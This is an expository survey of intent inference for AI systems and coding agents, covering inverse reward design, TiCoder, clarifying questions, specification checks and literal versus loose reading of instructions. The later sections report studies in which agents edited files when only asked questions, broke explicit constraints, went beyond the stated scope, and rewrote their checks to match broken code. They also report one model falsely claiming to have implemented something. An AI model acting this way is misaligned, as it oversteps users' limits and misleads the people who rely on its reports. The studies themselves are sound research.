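Her penalty is good evidence that she cares about the grass, but the robot can't infer anything from her silence about lava. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count is zero for every reward function she could have written. Changing the lava weight in w changes neither exp(β × w · φ̃) nor Z̃(w), so the robot is exactly as uncertain about lava as before.

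By the same reasoning, suppose the postcondition for a bank's deposit procedure never mentions account 8. If the person who wrote it never imagined a deposit procedure that would change account 8, the omission is poor evidence that they don't care about that account.

### Why the robot becomes cautious

Uncertainty about lava does not by itself keep the robot out of it. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, and each step reduces its reward by 1. The direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the detour takes eight.

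| Lava weight | Direct route | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the inferred weights takes the direct route over the unfamiliar ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample weights from the distribution it has inferred and choose the path that does best under the worst of them, so it goes round. They acknowledge that it would also go round if the ground were a heap of gold.

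Calculating Z̃(w) exactly is rarely possible, because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward function Alice could have written. One of the paper's approximations turns the problem back into learning from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's reward function, treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and applies the maximum-entropy method.

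"Inverse Reward Design" tested the approach on simulated grids. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. Robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. In another test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The literal robot could be drawn to the lava, while the cautious one went to the target that both sensors identified.

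The cautious robot also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements for each cell and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when Alice's reward depended on software that classified each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the software could misclassify lava as the target.

These experiments involved no human designers. The method also requires the robot to know which situations the designer considered and to be able to represent the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, for example, a weighted sum of those values would probably not capture what Alice wants.

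Later work reduces the uncertainty by getting more information from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions whose answers would be most informative. This did substantially better than the original method in test environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and so is unlikely to overlook a hazard such as lava in an environment that contains it. The system then combines these reward functions as evidence about a single goal.

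### A reward that only the person knows

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a machine watches a person go about their business. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with this. First, a robot that sees its owner wants coffee could learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to fetch coffee for the owner. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it.

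"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models goal inference as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. At each step both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. The robot gains by learning about θ, and the human gains by helping it learn, so nobody has to program either aim separately.

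In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. The robot assumes that the person simply makes the most valuable items.

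- If the person makes two staples, they are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25 as its estimate and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.
- If the person makes one of each, they are worth 1. The robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), which is less than the 51 from making one of each when θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, making two paperclips is worse than making one of each when θ is below 51/92. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, even though this pair is the most valuable on its own only when θ is exactly 0.5.

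Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well over ones that earn the most reward. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 different rewards, a robot learned more from demonstrations chosen to inform it than from expert ones, even though its learning method assumed an expert. (Milli and Dragan's theorem concerns the opposite risk, a robot that expects teaching from someone who isn't teaching.)

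They also prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a single-agent planning problem, which is much easier than the general problem for two players with private information. Their solution assumes that the human and the robot both follow a strategy fixed in advance, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends exact solutions to larger games, including a cooking task in which the robot must work out which recipe the person wants. The pair did better when the person chose actions that revealed the recipe and the robot interpreted them that way. The researchers still considered themselves far from handling real environments, which are continuous and have many more dimensions.

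## Turning a request into checks the user can confirm

The robots in these games learn what people want mostly by watching them. Someone who writes a request for a program can also confirm or correct the system's interpretation directly. They could do this by reading the program, but many users can't read code, and agents write it faster than people can review it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) proposes that language models also translate the request into statements that a computer can check. The user confirms the statements, and software tests or verifies the program against them.

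Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". A typical model writes a program that keeps one copy of each number, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. But a user who wanted to drop every number that appears more than once expected [1, 3, 4]. Here are three ways to write down that second reading:

| Form | What it states | How software checks it |
|---|---|---|
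| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on this list |
| Assertions | Every number in the result appears exactly once in the input, and every number that appears exactly once in the input is in the result | Evaluates both conditions whenever the program runs |
| Logical contract | The same two conditions, for every possible list | Tries to prove that the program always meets them |

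For some jobs, a domain-specific language can express the whole specification, and a compiler can produce the program from it. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which language models translate written descriptions of network data formats into such a language. 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 formats.

A logical contract covers more than a test, but it is harder for the user to judge. Most people can tell at a glance whether [1, 3, 4] is the output they wanted, but few could judge a page of logical conditions as quickly. Lahiri therefore suggests starting with tests where misunderstanding is most likely, and writing fuller specifications where reliability matters more.

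### Finding a question that separates the candidates

Users may not notice that their request is ambiguous, so the system has to find the ambiguity. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, does this by comparing programs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs for the request, and several tests.
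2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It picks the test that splits the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether the test is right.
4. If the user approves the test, TiCoder discards the candidates that fail it. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards the candidates that pass it. The user can also answer that the program need not handle this input, and then every candidate stays.
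5. TiCoder returns to step 3 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests. It then ranks the remaining candidates by how many of the generated tests they pass.

The score for step 3 is the smaller group divided by the larger one:

score = min(passing, failing) / max(passing, failing).

An even split scores 1, and a test on which all the candidates agree scores 0. Suppose that a model has written four programs for "remove duplicates":

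| Candidate | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | [3, 1, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy of each number | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [3, 1] | [1, 2, 3] |
| Keep the last copy of each number | [1, 3, 2, 4] | [1, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
| Keep one copy of each and sort them | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
| Drop every number that appears more than once | [1, 3, 4] | [1] | [1, 2, 3] |

The list [1, 2, 3] can't distinguish the four programs because they all return it unchanged. Asking whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 2, 3, 4] does, because only two of them return that output. If the user says no, the second and fourth programs remain. TiCoder can then show the user [3, 1, 3] with the output [1, 3]. If the user rejects that too, the only program left is the one that removes every number that appears more than once.

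With 16 candidate programs that all behave differently, the best yes-or-no questions halve the set each time, so it takes log₂ 16 = 4 questions to reach one candidate. No set of yes-or-no questions can guarantee this with fewer. Questions that each single out one candidate could take as many as 15. If the user types the correct output instead of answering yes or no, one question may be enough, if all 16 programs give different outputs for that input.

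This arithmetic holds only if one of the candidates is the program the user wants. Fakhoury and colleagues simulated users who always answered correctly and gave TiCoder 100 candidates for each of 427 short Python problems. Without questions, a program from GPT-4-turbo was right 69.8 per cent of the time. The top-ranked program was right 80.7 per cent of the time after one question and 83.1 per cent after five. For about 13 per cent of the problems, none of the 100 candidates was right, so asking more questions could not have helped.

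Real users also make mistakes, and the procedure cannot recover from them because a wrong answer discards every correct candidate. If each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the probability that the intended program remains after four questions is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip a question.

### Fifteen people and three tasks

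Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder with 15 people. Each person did three short tasks, deciding in each which of five programs, if any, matched a written description. Four of the programs had bugs. One of the three assistants showed all five programs. Another first asked the person to approve or reject two tests and removed the programs that contradicted the answers. The third gave only the test inputs and asked the person to supply the outputs.

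| | No questions | Approve or reject tests | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement from 40 to 84 per cent was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64 per cent and the differences in time were not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the mental load people reported.

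People found it harder to supply an answer than to judge one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the mistake if the assistant had proposed 3.

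The study's design also favoured TiCoder in some ways. The researchers chose tests guaranteed to eliminate at least one faulty program, and the candidate programs always included a correct one. Participants could not reword the request or edit the code. They also worked from someone else's description, so the study measured how well they understood a stated task, which may differ from how well people recognise their own unstated wishes. Most participants were academics, although Lahiri calls them professional developers.

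### Coding agents that ask before they build

TiCoder's method takes a lot of computation for large programs because it needs many complete candidates to compare. A coding agent can instead ask the user questions in ordinary language. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps on 500 problems from SWE-bench. GPT-4o shortened each problem report by removing details such as error messages. The study then compared agents given the full report, the short report, or the short report with a chance to question a simulated user. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, was given the full report and told which files needed changes.

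Asking questions increased the share of problems solved by up to 74 per cent relative to working from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54 per cent of its own. Claude Sonnet 4 took about 75 steps per problem with questions and 65 without.

Some questions were less useful than others. An agent can find the files that need changes by searching the code, but it may have to ask what behaviour the user expects. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change and then searched for them anyway. It solved 52 per cent of the problems where it asked this and 55 per cent of the others. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how different kinds of information affect success and uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

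The agents in Ambig-SWE rarely asked questions unless instructed to. Even when encouraged to ask, most could not reliably tell an incomplete report from a complete one. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which were right 89 and 84 per cent of the time. An agent that asks about every task would not miss incomplete reports, but it would interrupt users who had already said everything necessary. The benefit of asking may also differ in size for real reports, because GPT-4o removed more technical detail than real users with vague reports usually leave out.

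Newer agents ask better questions but still misunderstand some of the answers. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent can question a simulated client without limit, then builds the software with no further contact. In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, it takes a quiz of about five questions on what the client wants. The quiz tests whether the agent understood the client's answers, and it is run separately so that it can't give hints to the agent building the software.

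| Model | Jobs that passed every acceptance test | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |

An agent can get a fairly high quiz score and still fail many jobs, because missing one requirement fails the whole job. If an agent had an independent 87.5 per cent chance of understanding each of five requirements, it would understand all five in 0.875⁵, or 51 per cent, of jobs. GPT-6 Astra did better than that, perhaps because its misunderstandings were concentrated in a few difficult jobs. Some of its failures could also be programming errors on requirements it had understood.

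The simulated client was unusually helpful. It had the complete requirements, and a second instance of the same model checked its replies for accuracy before they reached the agent. A real client may answer vaguely, contradict an earlier answer, or not know the answer.

### Who checks the checks

A check can be wrong in two ways. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it does not reject correct programs, and *complete* if it rejects incorrect ones. A sorting specification that forbids repeated numbers in the output is unsound, because it rejects every correct program. One that requires only ordered output is sound but incomplete, because it accepts a program that always returns an empty list.

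Only the user can ultimately say whether a specification matches the intent, but tests that the user has approved can stand in for the user. Each test pairs an input with its right output. The specification is sound on these tests if it accepts all the pairs. To measure completeness, software alters the outputs and calculates

completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried.

Neither measurement needs a finished program, so a team can check a specification before anyone writes code for it.

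We can try this on the two assertions from the first table, which require the result to contain exactly the numbers that appear once in the input. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the correct output, [1, 3, 4], passes both assertions. The next table lists five altered outputs.

| Altered output | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | rejected | 2 appears twice in the input |
| [1, 3] | rejected | 4 is missing |
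| [1, 3, 4, 5] | rejected | 5 is not in the input |
| [4, 3, 1] | accepted | the assertions do not mention order |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | accepted | the assertions do not limit copies in the result |

Completeness on this test is 3/5. The last row shows that a specification meant for removing duplicates accepts an output that contains them. Whether [4, 3, 1] is wrong depends on whether the user cares about order, so measuring completeness still requires someone to decide which alterations are mistakes.

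Experts can miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a contract that GPT-4 wrote in the verification language Dafny for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. In symbols, the first condition was

x ∈ result ⇒ x ∈ a and x ∈ b, for every x.

Expert reviewers had labelled the contract "strong", but an empty list satisfies it because nothing requires the result to include the common elements. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts five results: [], [2], [3], [2, 3] and [3, 2]. Changing "implies" to "if and only if" leaves only [2, 3] and [3, 2]. Automated checks found this gap by altering outputs. They also found two inconsistent specifications in the same collection that the reviewers had missed.

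The method can miss a misreading of the request if the same model writes both the specification and the tests, because both may contain the same mistake. For the "remove duplicates" request, a model could write assertions that require one copy of each number and tests that expect [1, 2, 3, 4]. The specification would then score well on soundness and completeness but still be wrong for the user who wanted [1, 3, 4].

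Mathematicians have a similar problem when they translate a conjecture into a formal language so that an AI system can prove it. Lean can check the proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture. The Erdős–Straus conjecture provides a simple illustration. It states that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

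4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z.

Suppose someone writes this equation in Lean using division of natural numbers, which rounds down. Then 4/n is 0 for every n above 4, and 1/2 is also 0, so x = y = z = 2 works for all those n. The cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are easy to check separately. An AI system could prove this statement in a few lines, and Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the proof would have no bearing on the conjecture.

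Altering a correct example also exposes this mistake. For n = 5, the values 2, 4 and 20 are a solution, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20 = 4/5. Changing them to 2, 2 and 2 gives a sum of 3/2, yet the formal statement still accepts them. A mathematician would be suspicious of a three-line proof of a famous conjecture anyway, but someone formalising a less familiar problem, or a requirement for a payroll system, has no such warning.

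### Checks that copy the code

Coding agents increasingly write the checks as well as the program. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they write checks on 291 tasks from 13 real Python projects. (The benchmark is separate from SpecGuard, the system that looks for conflicts between descriptions and tests.) In each task, the agent received one written requirement, the project's code and a reference program, with no guarantee that the program was correct. It had to write checks and the inputs to run them on.

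The researchers ran the checks on the original program, a version that broke the requirement, and valid alternatives that differed only where the requirement allowed. They called a set of checks faithful if it rejected the broken version and accepted all the others.

| Model | Caught the broken version | Rejected a valid version | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
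| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

A set of checks is incomplete if it misses the broken version and unsound if it rejects a valid one. GPT-5.6 Sol finished level with GLM-5.3 because, on about 20 per cent of the tasks, its checks caught the broken version but also rejected a valid one. It would have ranked clearly first if the benchmark had counted only the faults caught.

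The researchers deliberately made the tasks hard by keeping only broken versions that had passed the project's own tests. The agents would presumably catch a larger share of more obvious faults. But their scores may still be too high, because checks that count as faithful could give the wrong result on a version that nobody tried.

Better inputs would fix only some of the failures. When Zhong and colleagues substituted inputs known to expose the missed violations, about three quarters still went undetected for Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about one third for GPT-5.6 Sol. All the false alarms came from checks that were stricter than the requirement, often because the agent had treated a detail of the reference program as mandatory.

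To test this explanation, Zhong and colleagues gave the agents the broken version as the reference on 100 of the tasks. They kept the written requirement the same and still instructed the agents to follow it over the code. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, and for Claude Opus 5 it fell from 52 to 21 per cent. When their checks rejected the reference, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually assumed the checks were wrong and changed them. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually blamed the program. This preserved their detection rates, but their checks now rejected the correct program on 29 and 41 per cent of the tasks, respectively.

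These results are a reason to write the checks before the program, or at least to have them written by a person or agent that has not seen the program. If an agent misreads "remove duplicates" and then derives its checks from the code it wrote, the checks are likely to confirm the misreading. The user can provide evidence independent of the code by approving a few of the expected outputs.

### Requirements that arrive late

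All of these methods work best when the user already knows the answer to each question. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an account of building a grading system with AI, describes a feature that met its specification exactly but was still wrong. The specification asked for a checkbox for each grading criterion, but it became clear only in use that the feature needed to provide readable feedback. Poor communication can't explain the mistake, because the developer, user and subject expert were the same person.

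The account distinguishes requirements that people can specify at the start, such as how to store the data, from those they discover by using a running program. In the freelance conversations that Li and colleagues used for SWE-Clar, an average of 69.2 per cent of the requirements missing from the initial request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, which supports asking questions at the start. The rest appeared later, sometimes much later.

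Users of coding agents also state some requirements only after work has begun. *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026) summarises a September 2026 paper in which Jiang, Cheng and colleagues examined 3,553 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a collection of open-source developers' work with coding agents. In 18 to 22 per cent of what the researchers call clean-start sessions, the user stated at least one requirement only after the agent had begun to edit files.

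After a late requirement, agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of their own code over the next five edits, compared with 29.4 after similar points in the same sessions where no requirement arrived. The ratio is 1.96 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). Stricter matching lowered it to 1.66 (0.97 to 2.71), so the size of the effect is uncertain. The line counts are also too high, because the method can count reformatting and renamed files as deletions.

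Few of the late requirements reversed an earlier one. About 89 per cent neither followed from what the user had already said nor contradicted it, so the original specification had left the matter open. Nearly half narrowed the acceptable solutions, and about a third added something new.

Jiang and colleagues attributed 82 per cent of the late requirements to users' preferences and 16 per cent to their reactions to the program so far. "The 2× Rework Tax" interprets the first figure to mean that users could almost always have stated these requirements at the start, and recommends that agents ask questions before editing anything. But a transcript shows only when a user stated a preference, and the user may have formed it just before then. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) found that in projects with several sessions, later sessions changed what the software was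 supposed to do rather than just carrying out the first session's plan.

A concrete question can help users decide what they want. Someone who asks for the shared elements of two lists may not think about repeats until TiCoder asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. This works for small functions, where one example shows the whole result. For a grading system, the user may need to read the feedback on a real assignment before knowing what is wrong with it.

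Waiting may do little harm in such cases. In a controlled experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave agents one constraint either at the start or in a second round. Agents that received it late changed about 9 more lines in the second round, and their final programs passed 92.9 per cent of the tests, compared with 95.0 per cent for the others. One of the two agents changed fewer lines in total when the constraint came late. However, these were small tasks with a single missing constraint, and adding a requirement late could do far more harm if it affects the design of a large system.

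## Instructions in ordinary language, read too literally or too freely

Most requests reach a coding agent as ordinary sentences without agreed checks, so the agent has to work out what the user is asking for. Reading a request *too literally* means following its exact words when the user wanted more, or when doing so no longer serves the user's purpose. Reading it *too freely* means doing more than the user asked for, or something different.

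An agent can read the same request too literally or too freely, depending on what the user wants. Suppose a user writes, "Can you suggest some changes to this function?" Listing ideas is too literal if the user wanted the agent to improve the code, but rewriting the function is too free if the user wanted to choose among the ideas first.

### Correcting what the user typed

In the 1960s, Warren Teitelman built DWIM ("do what I mean"), an early system that interpreted instructions freely. It later became part of Interlisp, a Lisp programming environment. When a program called a function that did not exist, Lisp normally stopped with an error. DWIM compared the unknown name with names already in use, and if one was close enough, it substituted that name and carried on. It also allowed for a missed shift key. On the terminals of the time, 8 and 9 shared keys with the parentheses, so DWIM could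 read "N9" as "N)".

Users could choose a cautious mode, in which DWIM asked before making corrections, or a trusting mode, in which it made most of them without asking. Critics complained that Teitelman had tuned it to his own typing mistakes and joked that the name stood for "Do What Teitelman Means".

The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes a worse guess at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where Teitelman had added DWIM to the command interpreter. Backup files there had names ending in a dollar sign. A programmer tried to remove them by typing "delete *$", where the asterisk stands for any name. There were no backup files, so DWIM interpreted the command as "delete *" and began to delete every file on the disk. The programmer stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

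The story is folklore and may be exaggerated. Dropping the dollar sign is as small a correction as fixing a misspelt function name, but it did far more harm because the user could not reject it before the files were deleted.

### Dijkstra's case for refusing to guess

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in a short note from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, that it was a mistake even to want machines that people could instruct in ordinary language. Supporters expected such machines to make life easier for people by taking on more of the work. Dijkstra replied that people and machines also have to communicate, and that a vaguer language can require so much more communication that both end up with more work.

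Dijkstra also pointed to the history of programming. Early computers ran whatever they received, so a misprint produced a wrong answer. Later languages had stricter rules, so many silly mistakes produced an error message instead. Some programmers found the messages more annoying than wrong results, but Dijkstra considered them progress. He called formal texts "an amazingly effective tool for ruling out all sorts of nonsense" that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. By this standard, the right response to "delete *$" was to report that no such files existed.

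Formal languages reject badly formed text, but they still accept well-formed mistakes, such as the sorting specification that allows an empty list.

Refusing to guess also disadvantages people who cannot write the formal text. The Excel users whom Gulwani studied waited days for an expert to turn their examples into a formula. Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. Language models have since been built, but his concern about using such machines has held up better. A program written from an English sentence is still a formal text, so every ambiguity in the sentence has to be resolved, often by the model and without the user noticing.

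### How language models came to follow instructions

Training a model to continue text does not make it follow instructions. OpenAI illustrated this with GPT-3, its leading model in 2020. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since a web page containing one such line might well be a list of exercises.

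OpenAI trained a version called InstructGPT to answer the request instead, and described it in the 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The first author is Long Ouyang, the same researcher who had earlier described program synthesizers as truthful but not helpful, and who had since joined OpenAI. The method had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
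2. The model then wrote several answers to each of many prompts, and contractors ranked them from best to worst. A second model, the *reward model*, learned to give each answer a score r that predicted these rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model so that its answers got higher scores.

The reward model treats the difference between two scores as a probability:

P(contractor prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

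With equal scores the probability is 50 per cent, and with a difference of 2 it is about 88 per cent. In the third step, the quantity to maximise is roughly

r(answer) − β × log[P_new(answer) / P_old(answer)],

where P_old is the probability of the answer under the model from the first step, and β sets how much a departure from that model costs. Without this penalty, training could drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to score highly.

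Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. So a small amount of training on human judgements did more for instruction-following than a hundredfold increase in size.

The contractors were mostly working from requests that OpenAI's customers had written, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. They agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. The reward model therefore learned the contractors' guesses about what customers meant, which may differ from what a particular customer meant.

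### Developers adjust how literally models read

A model will add more useful extras if its trainers reward them, and fewer if they reward strict compliance. Developers have adjusted their models in both directions.

In its guide to GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, OpenAI writes that it trained the model to follow instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors", which had inferred intent more liberally. Prompts written for older models might stop working, because GPT-4.1 was less likely to infer unstated rules. But developers could almost always correct unwanted behaviour with one firm, clear sentence.

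Anthropic made similar changes. Its *Claude 4 best practices* told customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier models that they might now have to ask for it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it reported that the model takes instructions literally, where previous models "interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts entirely". A more literal model can therefore do more work as well as less, because a model that reads instructions loosely may skip something the user requested.

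Three months later, the company loosened some of its instructions to Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes the removal of over 80 per cent of the agent's standing instructions for newer models. One deleted rule told the agent to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. The replacement tells it to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. Anthropic measured no loss on its coding evaluations, but tests of whether code works would probably miss an unwanted comment or an extra file.

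Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which in November 2026 covered models up to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, still advises users to ask explicitly for anything beyond what the task strictly requires. It warns that a request to "suggest some changes" will sometimes get only suggestions, even when the user wanted the changes made. Developers can add a standing instruction that tells the model either to infer the most useful likely action and proceed, or to give information and recommendations when the request is ambiguous and edit files only when the user explicitly asks.

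OpenAI's latest advice, from December 2026, tries to get more action out of a model that tends to wait. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and stop for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The suggested remedy is an instruction to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and keep working. The model should stop to ask only if:

- the scope of the task changes significantly
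- something concrete blocks the work
- the user has to make a decision
- the next action is irreversible or destructive.

### What the companies say they want

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, says that a model should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one may be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so substantive edits would be too liberal.

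Askell and Carlsmith apply the same idea to code. A model that notices other bugs while fixing one should point them out but need not fix them. If a user asks for an edit "so the tests don't fail" and the model can't find a general solution, it should tell the user instead of writing code that works only for the tests. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not ask unnecessary questions on simple tasks.

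OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to consider "not just the literal wording of instructions, but also the underlying intent". A model may keep the user's long-term goals in mind, but it may pursue them only in ways "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user describes a conflict with a colleague, for example, the model can suggest what to say but must never send the colleague a message itself.

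The two policies would often lead to the same action and differ more in how they reach it. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and it asks the model to balance the user's immediate request against deeper goals and unstated standards. OpenAI requires a *scope of autonomy*, an understanding between user and model about which goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The model must stay within this scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's best interest, though it may explain why a wider scope would help and ask for one.

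A fixed boundary is easier to check than good judgement, but somebody still has to interpret it, because users rarely specify exactly where it lies. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's strategy "do what I mean" and accepts that it is necessary and that language models are good at it. But thezvi objects that following the spirit of rules could have bad consequences in much more capable systems, which could reason from a rule's purpose to actions that nobody intended.

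Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and both acknowledge that the models do not always behave this way.

### What developers complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search transcripts of 20,574 real coding-agent sessions for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded claims that the transcript did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes, each of which could have more than one label.

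| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| The agent misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| The agent went beyond the stated scope | 10.20% |

In 44 per cent of the misreadings, the developer had left out something important and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. For instance, one developer asked for pagination and meant pages to click through, but the agent built endless scrolling. In many of the cases where the agent broke a constraint, it had read the instruction too freely. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration, which a more literal agent would have avoided.

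The study is less likely to detect excessive literalness. When an agent does exactly what the words say and the user wanted more, the user may send another request, which does not look like an objection. Users may also fix small problems themselves without mentioning them. The shares therefore reflect what developers complain about and are weak evidence of which error is more common.

### Agents that act on a question

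Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether coding agents treat a question as a request for changes. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue them as the user, asking only questions such as "why is this slow?" and never requesting a change. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

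In one session, Kimi K3 reasoned that the message was a question but "might be inviting a solution", and then edited a file. The guess is understandable, because people do ask "why is this slow?" when they want something made faster. Anthropic's guide describes the opposite problem, where a user who says "suggest" may want the changes made.

The rates depend on what counts as an unwanted edit. A person checked ten of the verdicts and disagreed with three, each time because the agent had changed only comments or documentation. If such edits were excluded, perhaps half of the reported cases would remain, though ten checks are too few for a precise estimate.

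### Asked again to improve clean code

*Refactoring* means reorganising code without changing what it does. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked agents to refactor code that was already in good shape. The code came from 50 short textbook programs and 10 highly graded student projects. In each session, a simulated developer made ten requests without naming a file, a problem or a reason. Five models each worked on all 60 programs, for a total of 3,000 turns. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns, or 15 per cent.

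The researchers measured the amount of editing as

churn = (lines added + lines deleted + lines edited) / lines in the original program,

summed over the turns. A churn of 8 on a 100-line program means 800 changed lines. The table gives averages for four of the models on the textbook programs.

| Model | First turn without an edit | Churn up to that turn | Churn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.41 | 6.69 |
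| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.22 | 1.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.52 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | never stopped | 30.97 | none |

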